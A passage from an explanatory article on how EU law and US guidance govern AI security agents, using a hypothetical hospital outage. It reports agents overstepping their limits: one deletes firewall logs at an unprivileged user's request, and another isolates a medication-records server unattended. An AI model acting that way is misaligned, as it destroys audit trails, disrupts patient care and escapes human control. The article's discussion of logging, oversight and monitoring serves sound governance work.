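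The guidance recommends giving an agent only the access each task needs, issuing temporary credentials for high-impact actions and checking every request afresh. In one of its scenarios, an agent with broad access to company devices is asked to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The person asking is not on the privileged IT team, but the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, a deletion that narrower permissions would have prevented.

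The agencies therefore want agents to have no write access to logs and a person to review any request to delete logs. They recommend recording tool calls, retrieved information, permission changes, decisions and internal reasoning, and comparing the agent's reports with independent monitoring. They admit that long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find.

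NIST, the US standards institute, publishes more general advice. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, but it doesn't specify which of an agent's actions need approval. NIST's zero-trust guidance, which the joint guidance cites, covers permissions. Under zero trust, software checks each request for access, even from programs already inside the network. In August 2025, NIST also proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

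| Document | Force | When it matters to a security agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the agent is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Whenever an organisation uses an agent at work |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | When the agent alone makes a decision that significantly affects a person |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Binding through national law | When a covered organisation has a significant incident |
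| Commission's draft guidelines | Advice | When a provider classifies the agent |
| Joint agency guidance and NIST framework | Advice | When an organisation sets approvals, permissions and logging |

### A hospital server at night

In a hypothetical case, a security agent at an EU hospital mistakes a late backup for data theft. At 02:40 on a Sunday, it isolates the server that holds patients' medication records. Nobody is on duty in the SOC. A nurse reports the outage to the night manager at 03:10, and the wards work from paper until an analyst reconnects the server at 07:20.

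If the agent were high-risk and the Act's duties already applied, someone would have to be able to stop it at 02:40, because Article 14 requires effective oversight whenever the system is in use. An analyst at home with a phone and remote access might be enough, but one who can't be reached until morning would not be. Whoever is on call would also need the authority and means to reconnect the server.

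However, this agent is probably not high-risk, because hospitals are not on the Act's critical-infrastructure list and the agent is not part of a medical device. If a cloud company hosted the server and ran the agent, the company might count as critical digital infrastructure, but the exclusion for cybersecurity would still be an obstacle to classifying the agent as high-risk. Under the joint guidance, which is clearer, the hospital should either have someone on call to approve such isolations or not let the agent make them. That advice is not binding, but NIS2 does require proportionate measures for handling incidents and keeping services running. A regulator could reasonably ask how an unattended agent with this power fits those measures.

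The outage is probably a significant incident, since nurses had no electronic medication records for more than four hours. If the hospital became aware of it at 03:10, the early warning is due by 03:10 on Monday and the fuller report by 03:10 on Wednesday. But the agent had recorded the isolation at 02:40, and NIS2 has no rule on whether an organisation can become aware of something through its software, so a cautious hospital would count from then. Its log should show the backup traffic that the agent misread, the rule that allowed the isolation, and when each service failed and returned.

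The hospital answers to the regulator, even if an outside firm runs its SOC. NIS2 requires senior managers to approve and oversee security measures, and they can be held liable if the organisation breaches its duties. The firm may owe the hospital damages under its contract. If the outage harmed a patient, the agent's vendor might also be liable. New EU rules on defective products cover software, but only software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. The vendor might argue that the hospital's own prompt caused the error, and the saved prompt and model versions would then be evidence in court.

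If the agent were high-risk, the hospital would also have to report serious harm to a patient, immediately to the provider and then to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the website Springlex reproduces, includes death and serious harm to health.

### Responsibility without the power to intervene

After such a night, the hospital might name its night technician as the agent's overseer. If the technician has no training on the agent and no right to reconnect servers, the appointment only changes who gets the blame, which is a common objection to legal duties of human oversight. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a related concern that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result. The joint guidance acknowledges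 that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

The AI Act's wording addresses much of this objection. Article 26 places the duty on the hospital, not the technician, and the hospital would breach it by appointing someone who lacked competence, training, authority or support. Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to override and stop the system. In another piece, the IAPP argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It would expect evidence such as a named reviewer, the reviewer's powers, the events that trigger intervention and a route for escalation.

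The law is weaker on automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of it, but analysts who know that an agent makes mistakes can still accept its wrong verdicts, as analysts did in Microsoft's phishing trial. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

These protections also cover only high-risk systems, so the hospital's technician would probably not benefit from them even after 2027. The hospital can still adopt the same conditions in its own policy. It could train the technician, provide a working stop control, and state in writing that the technician may reconnect a server at night without asking permission.
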